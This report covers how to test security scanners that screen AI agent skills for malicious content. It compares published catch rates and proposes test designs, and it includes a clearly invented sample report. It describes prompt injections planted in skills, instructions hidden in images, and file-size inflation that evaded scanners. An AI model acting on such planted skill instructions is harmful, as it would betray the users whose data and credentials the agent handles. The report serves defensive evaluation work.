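They selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had rated as serious risks, left out those without a useful surrounding repository, and randomly sampled 3,000. They could download the repositories for 2,887. A language model judged whether each skill's subject, code and documentation fitted the project, and whether the repository itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

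The check cost about one cent per skill and suggests that many of the original flags were false alarms. Of 20 randomly sampled flagged repositories, 18 were still available, and two reviewers judged all 18 benign. But with none malicious in 18, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 18%, so the sample can't confirm a malicious rate as low as 0.52%.

The definition of "suspicious" also leaves out an important kind of attack, a malicious skill planted in an honest project. It covers only skills that fit their repository when the repository itself looks suspicious, as in the 15 cases. The language model saw only part of each repository, with at most 100 lines from each of up to three code files, so it could miss a payload elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

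The 0.52% describes a sample of skills that two scanners had flagged. The study did not apply the same check to skills the scanners had passed, so the figure is not an estimate of how many marketplace skills are malicious.

### A reference standard from 276 skills

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, went further by having people label skills that no scanner had flagged. They began with 61,990 ClawHub listings from June 2026 that had results from VirusTotal, a static scanner and a scanner based on a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 listings (38%). All three passed 37,842 and all three flagged only 446.

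To judge whether the scanners' verdicts were correct, Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files the scanners had checked. They kept only listings whose current files matched an archive from 20 March, which left 276. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154.

They divided the 276 skills into ten groups. Seven covered the possible combinations of scanner flags, and three divided the unflagged skills by how much evidence they contained of sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or using credentials. They then sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills, including at least one from every group.

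Two people with software security experience independently labelled the 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They judged that 69 skills had a definite concern that warranted human review and that 111 did not. These labels serve as the reference standard for the scanners' verdicts. A skill can warrant review even if its author meant no harm, so the standard covers more than malware.

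The sample contained a larger share of some groups than others, so Xiong and Zhang weighted the results. For example, if they had sampled 10 skills from a group of 30, each would have counted as three. The weighted rates estimate how the scanners would have done on all 276:

| Scanner | Precision (95% interval) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% (56–78) | 61.1% (53–70) | 81.3% (76–87) |
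| Static | 74.8% (57–92) | 21.7% (17–27) | 95.4% (92–99) |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (39–63) | 25.1% (19–31) | 84.5% (81–88) |

Sensitivity, or the catch rate, here means the share of skills needing review that the scanner flagged. Specificity is the share of the other skills that it correctly passed, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. VirusTotal flagged 25.1% of the skills that needed review and 15.5% of those that didn't, so its flags did little to separate the two groups. These rates don't measure how well it finds known malware.

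Among skills that no scanner had flagged, an estimated 24% still needed review. Combining this rate with the others gives an estimate that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review. The language-model scanner caught about 65 of them, and all three scanners together caught about 70. Adding the other two scanners therefore caught about five more skills that needed review, but raised false alarms from about 32 to 52.

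Xiong and Zhang limit their rates to the pool of 276 skills because it is small and unusual. It makes up less than 0.5% of the listings, and all of its skills had stayed unchanged since March, while many others on the marketplace were newer. The study's main advance is that Xiong and Zhang also read unflagged skills, without which they could not have estimated a catch rate.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

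If all three scanners in *After the Party* were answering the same yes-or-no question, such as "Is this skill malicious?", at least one would be wrong on each of the 23,702 listings where they disagreed. Across three verdicts for each of the 61,990 listings, the average error rate would be at least 12.7%.

Scanners that disagree may be measuring different things. Koc and colleagues describe a skill called whoop-central that connects an agent to a user's health data. SkillSpector gives it a risk score of 100, while ClawHub's verdict is clean. Both can be right, because the skill handles sensitive data, but openly and for its stated purpose. An antivirus engine that found no known malware in it would also be right.

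A scanner can inspect something that the others ignore and still make mistakes about it, so OpenClaw goes too far in concluding from this kind of difference that the disagreement doesn't point to a problem with any of the scanners. To check for such mistakes, researchers would need a separate label for each question: whether the files contain known malware, whether the skill has more authority than its purpose requires, and whether its instructions would harm the user.

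Agreement between scanners doesn't show that their verdicts are correct either. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled repositories from skills that two scanners had both flagged as serious risks, and their reviewers found nothing malicious in the 18 repositories they could inspect.

Scanners can also agree by missing the same attack. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One skill's file size had been inflated past the scanners' limits, and neither ClawScan nor VirusTotal detected it.

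### What a labelled random sample would add

To estimate a scanner's catch rate on a live marketplace, reviewers need to read a random sample that includes both flagged and unflagged skills, because the rate depends on how many attacks the scanner caught and how many it missed.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a scanner flags 1,000 of 10,000 skills. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged skills and find 20 attacks, which suggests 100 among all the flagged skills. They also read 500 of the 9,000 unflagged skills and find one attack, which suggests 18 misses. The estimated catch rate is 100 / 118, or about 85%. If they had read only the flagged skills, they could have estimated precision, at about 10%, but not the catch rate.

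The estimate is still very uncertain because it depends on a single missed attack. The 95% interval for one attack in 500 is about 0.04% to 1.1%, or about three to 101 missed attacks across the marketplace. Even if the count of 100 caught attacks is exact, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 97%. Reading more unflagged skills would narrow that range far more than reading more flagged ones.

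Koc and colleagues propose a human-labelled version of their dataset that focuses on difficult cases, such as those where the scanners disagree. This would be an efficient way to study disputed verdicts. Estimating a catch rate would also require a random sample of the 31,853 skills that none of the three scanners flagged, with results weighted so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the marketplace.

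## Test designs that make a catch rate more informative

Catch rates published for Cisco's Skill Scanner in 2026 include 2.5% (Wang, Liu and colleagues), 35.6% and 92.7% (both from Guo and colleagues), and 91% (*The Devil Wears Markdown*). Each may be correct for its own test.

| Catch rate | Test skills | Mode | Files read | What counted as a flag | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 839 malicious and 545 benign, from three held-out sources | No language model | SKILL.md only | A high or critical finding | 1.1% |
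| 35.6% | 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign, from MalSkillBench | No language model | Whole skill | Not stated | 9.6% |
| 91% | 80 malicious and 60 benign, from several collections | No language model | Whole skill | Any finding | 55% |
| 92.7% | 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign, from MalSkillBench | With GPT-5.4-mini | Whole skill | Not stated | 36.6% |

Only the two MalSkillBench results can be compared fairly. Guo and colleagues ran both configurations on the same skills, so the 57-point gap measures what the language model added on that corpus, though it also raised more false alarms. Any other pair of results differs in several ways at once, including the scanner's version. The tests that produced the 2.5% and the 91% used different revisions of its code.

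Some of these differences measurably change the results on their own. When medium findings also counted as flags, the scanner's catch rate on the whole of MaliciousSkillBench rose from 6.4% to 12.7%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. The choice of attacks matters more. Without a language model, the scanner catches 18.7% of the prompt injections in MalSkillBench and 72.0% of the mixed attacks. Reading only SKILL.md also leaves out evidence, since malicious logic typically sits in the accompanying scripts, according to *SkillsMetric* (2026), a study that scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills.

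Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always raise its catch rate. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, the model filters what the rules find, and Yang, Ying and colleagues counted 109 attacks that the rules alone had blocked but the filtered version let through. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the catch rate of Cisco's scanner fell from 91% to 85% when the researchers added a small language model, but they also changed what counted as a flag, from any finding to the scanner's own verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe that verdict as requiring a high or critical finding, so the stricter criterion could explain the whole drop.

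The average of the four figures is 55%, which isn't the catch rate of any version of the scanner on any set of attacks. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports another result for the scanner with a language model, a catch rate of 97.03% on SkillTrustBench with a false-alarm rate of 53.68%. Including it would raise the average to 64% without any change to the scanner.

Reporting all settings would prevent most bad comparisons, but it wouldn't show whether a catch rate holds for attacks outside the test. That depends on where the test attacks came from and who had seen them.

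### Sealed test sets and the dispute over openness

Test organisers can publish one set of attacks for development and keep another sealed. Developers may write rules for the public attacks or train scanners on them. The organisers then run each scanner on the sealed set and publish the score. A rule that matches only the wording of a public attack does not raise this score, provided that the organisers kept each family of related attacks within one set.

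Sealing works best for scanners that run on the organisers' own computers. Part of Snyk's analysis runs on Snyk's servers, so testing it means sending the sealed skills to the company. VirusTotal shares the files it receives with security companies. After testing an online scanner, the organisers have to assume the skills are no longer secret and replace them.

Lakera, a company that sells a prompt-injection detector, keeps a private set of this kind for its Prompt Injection Test, or PINT. The set has over 4,000 texts, many of them harmless, including some that resemble attacks. Lakera publishes the code for running the test but not the texts, so competitors can't train on them. Lakera's own detector ranked first in the results it published. It may have been the best, but outsiders can't check the labels or compare the texts with Lakera's training data. A reported PINT result also may not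 come from the private set. ATR's documentation gives one for 850 items, which can't be the full set.

Good evidence supports open test sets. Yang, Ying and colleagues could dispute 62 of 157 published malicious labels because they had access to the labelled skills. If a tenth of the attacks in a sealed set were inert, a perfect scanner would score 90%, and its developers couldn't prove that the fault was in the test set. Open sets also let other researchers find duplicates.

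But it is easy to tune a scanner to an open set, and the set may expose material that is dangerous to publish. Wang, Liu and colleagues withheld the exact text of five malicious skills because it contained sensitive credentials, and released cleaned versions instead.

Organisers can keep the test set secret during the test and still let outsiders check it afterwards. Before the test, they publish a cryptographic hash of each skill together with its label. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. After the test, they release the skills and labels so that outsiders can confirm that nothing has changed and challenge the labels. Every edition of the test then needs new attacks, and the labels stay unchecked until the release unless the organisers let an outside reviewer read a sample in confidence.

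### Attacks newer than the scanner

If developers freeze a scanner on 1 March, an attack first written in April can't have influenced its rules. Malware researchers have used this idea for years. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues examined tests of Android malware detectors, many of which had randomly split apps from several years into training and test sets. A detector could therefore be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014, with knowledge of malware that didn't exist in 2014. When the researchers trained published detectors only on older apps and tested them on newer ones, the detectors performed much worse than the original studies had reported.

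They also required the test to have a realistic share of malware, and the harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period. If all the attacks in a skill test date from May and all the benign skills from January, a detector can tell them apart by anything that changed in between, such as a new file layout.

A skill scanner is hard to freeze for testing because a version number fixes its rules, but not a language model that another company hosts or a malware database that changes every day. Testers can switch off online lookups, but then they aren't testing the product as people use it. They could instead scan each new skill on the day it appears and again a month later. The difference in catch rate would show how much the scanner depends on someone else reporting the attack first.

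Testers also have to wait for new attacks, and those that arrive may be hundreds of copies from a single campaign. An attacker can upload a skill in February and again in April under another name, so a recent attack isn't necessarily new. Testers should therefore remove anything that closely matches an attack from before the freeze.

### Held-out sources and independent attackers

Holding out a whole source or family of attacks tests a detector on unfamiliar material without waiting for new attacks to appear. It takes little extra work because the skills already exist, but the result depends on which source is held out. Wang, Liu and colleagues held out four sources one at a time, and their text classifier's false-alarm rate ranged from 50% to 93%. They declined to combine the four results into a single score, and the separate results are more informative.

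Only the people who train a detector can hold a source of attacks out of its training, though. A buyer gets the finished product and usually doesn't know which attacks its developers studied.

To test a finished scanner, testers can commission attacks from a team with no connection to its developers. The testers give this team a list of harms to attempt and tasks for the skills to perform, such as sending invoices, but not the scanner's rules or the public development set. A second team writes or collects honest skills for the same tasks. If each task has both honest and malicious versions, the scanner can't tell them apart by subject.

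Having a separate team write the attacks reduces the risk that a scanner does well because the same person came up with both the attacks and the rules. This design also takes the most work. At half a day per attack (an invented figure), 240 attacks would take 120 working days. An unskilled team would make every scanner look good, so the testers should at least confirm that each attack works. They should also disclose whether the team could try its attacks on the scanner first, since that would make it a test against adaptive attackers.

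### Repeated runs

A scanner that uses a language model may flag a skill in one run and pass it in the next, which a single run can't reveal. Suppose it always flags 70 of 100 attacks, never flags 10, and has an even chance of flagging each of the other 20. Its average catch rate is 80%. But an attacker who can submit the same skill five times will get almost all of those 20 past the scanner at least once, so it would flag only about 71 of the 100 attacks on all five tries.

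Repeating the test is a poor substitute for adding attacks. The typical chance error in the average catch rate is:

standard error = √((V + U / k) / n)

Here n is the number of attacks and k is the number of runs. V is the variance between attacks in their chance of being caught, and U is the average variance from one run to the next on the same attack. In the example, V is 0.11 and U is 0.05. With one run, the error is 4.0 percentage points. Five runs reduce it only to 3.5 points, while a single run on 500 different attacks would reduce it to 1.8.

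The number of runs needed depends on what the testers want to learn. Three to five may be enough to find unstable verdicts, though even that can be slow and costly with a scanner such as AI-Infra-Guard. Sandbox results can vary too. *The Devil Wears Markdown* uses an agent to decide what to try in the sandbox and acknowledges that the evidence may vary between runs.

### From delivery to harm

Users want to know how often a scanner prevents harm as well as how often it flags an attack. To measure that, testers can place a malicious skill in a test marketplace and follow it through installation and use until, for example, a fake password reaches a server they control. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) recommend testing the whole attack chain wherever possible. A product gets credit for stopping the attack at any point,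 even if it missed an earlier step.

The testers first run every attack with the product switched off. Suppose they have 100 attacks and 20 fail because the agent's language model refuses them. They then switch the product on and run the other 80. It stops 50, raises an alert on 10 without preventing the harm, and misses 20. It has prevented 50 of 80 attacks (62.5%) and detected 60 of 80 (75%). If the testers also counted the 20 refusals, its prevention rate would rise to 70 of 100 (70%), which would credit the product with attacks that the language model stopped.

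AMTSO's rules separate these results by normally counting an attack as a valid test only if it can cause harm when the product is absent. This rule is stricter than MalSkillBench's, so an AMTSO-style test with the same agent might exclude the prompt injections that the agent refused.

Full-chain tests can also cover updates. For an attack like postmark-mcp, the tester would install the clean version, let the product record it, and then deliver the malicious one. AMTSO warns that resetting the product between the two steps would erase what it had recorded. However, full-chain tests are slow and need fake data and servers that can't harm anyone else. Their results also depend on the agent, because an agent that refuses fewer attacks leaves more for the security product to stop.

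### Three documents on testing

AMTSO's guidelines are a draft for review (version 0.1, 18 June 2026). Most of the contributors work for security companies or testing laboratories, including Gen Digital, F-Secure and AV-TEST. The companies are therefore helping to write the rules for judging their own products, although some of the rules, such as giving no credit for a model's refusals, would lower their scores.

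The guidelines cover products that claim to protect AI agents, whether they inspect prompts, tools, skills or actions. They exclude ordinary antivirus testing, attacks on a model's training, and a model's own resistance to jailbreaks. This first version focuses on cases where a tester can observe what the agent does, so a marketplace scan done before any agent runs is at the edge of its scope. AMTSO allows tests of a single stage if the report identifies them as such.

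To measure false alarms, AMTSO wants testers to include legitimate work that looks risky, such as an approved bulk export of data or a scan for exposed passwords that a developer has requested. Reports should give these results separately from the attack scores. In its guidelines, AMTSO sets no minimum number of harmless cases and doesn't ask for precision at a realistic prevalence, but it does ask for the origin of the attacks, repeated runs where results vary, and error margins. The minimum contents of a report don't include the age of the attacks or whether the developers had already seen them, and both are worth adding in a final version.

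AMTSO also says that testers shouldn't penalise a product for missing attacks it doesn't claim to detect, such as instructions hidden in images. That is fair to the vendor, but users are still exposed to those attacks. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) contains 36 skills with malicious instructions in their teaching images. None of five scanners, including Cisco's, flagged more than 11.1% of these skills, and most of the flags were for content that was also in the clean versions. A report should therefore name the attack types the test left out.

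*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of agents rather than of the products that protect them. Four China Mobile researchers published it in July as an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the body that develops internet standards. The draft expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Each of its 55 metrics is the share of test cases that the agent passes. Late responses count as failures, so an agent can't improve its score by timing out.

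A single pass rate is harder to interpret than separate rates for attacks and harmless requests. For example, one metric uses web pages with hidden instructions. If every page in the test contains an attack, an agent could pass by refusing to read any of them. Other metrics cover tasks such as keeping complete logs, so an overall rating could combine resistance to attacks with good record-keeping.

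The *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project from the software security nonprofit OWASP, has the narrower aim of regression testing. It turns known ways of abusing an agent into tests that developers can rerun whenever they change a prompt, model or tool. OWASP prioritizes a stable test format over benchmark-style scoring.

### A completed report for an invented scanner

The sample below follows AMTSO's list of minimum contents where it applies to a scanner that runs before installation, and adds the dates and the developers' prior access. ExampleScan and all the results are invented.

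| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | ExampleScan 3.2.0, frozen on 1 March 2026; scans skills before installation |
| Settings | Default rules plus the language model ExampleLM 2, running on the testers' computers; online lookups off |
| Files read | The whole skill folder except images |
| Rule for a flag | A high or critical finding in at least two of three runs, fixed on the development set |
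| Attacks | 240, each from a different template; an independent team wrote them from April to June 2026 |
| Check on attacks | All 240 caused the intended harm in a sandbox without the scanner |
| Benign skills | 600 from the same three months; two reviewers read each one |
| Prior access | The developers had 100 public development attacks, never saw the test items and submitted one version; the attack team never saw the scanner |
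| Release | Hashes published before the test; skills and labels due in January 2027 |

The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals:

| Test items | Flagged | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in scripts | 74 of 80 | 92.5% | 85% to 97% |
| Malicious instructions in text | 48 of 80 | 60% | 49% to 70% |
| Mixed code and instructions | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| Fake prerequisites | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
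| **All attacks** | 184 of 240 | 76.7% | 71% to 82% |
| Benign skills that use credentials or install software | 15 of 150 | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| Other benign skills | 3 of 450 | 0.7% | 0.2% to 1.9% |
| **All benign skills** | 18 of 600 | 3% | 1.9% to 4.7% |

**Errors.** The scanner timed out in all three runs on six attacks and nine benign skills. The table counts these as not flagged. A marketplace that also held unscanned skills for review would stop 190 attacks (79.2%) and hold 27 benign skills (4.5%).

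**Repeated runs.** The scanner flagged 170 attacks in all three runs, 14 in two runs, 8 in one and 48 in none.

**Expected precision.** If 1% of a marketplace's skills were malicious and the rates above held, about 21% of flags would be correct. The test deliberately included many benign skills that use credentials or install software. If such skills made up 5% of the marketplace's benign skills instead of 25%, about 41% of flags would be correct.

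The test did not cover MCP servers, instructions in images, updates after installation, downloads that change after the scan, harm from combining several skills, or attackers who had practised against ExampleScan.
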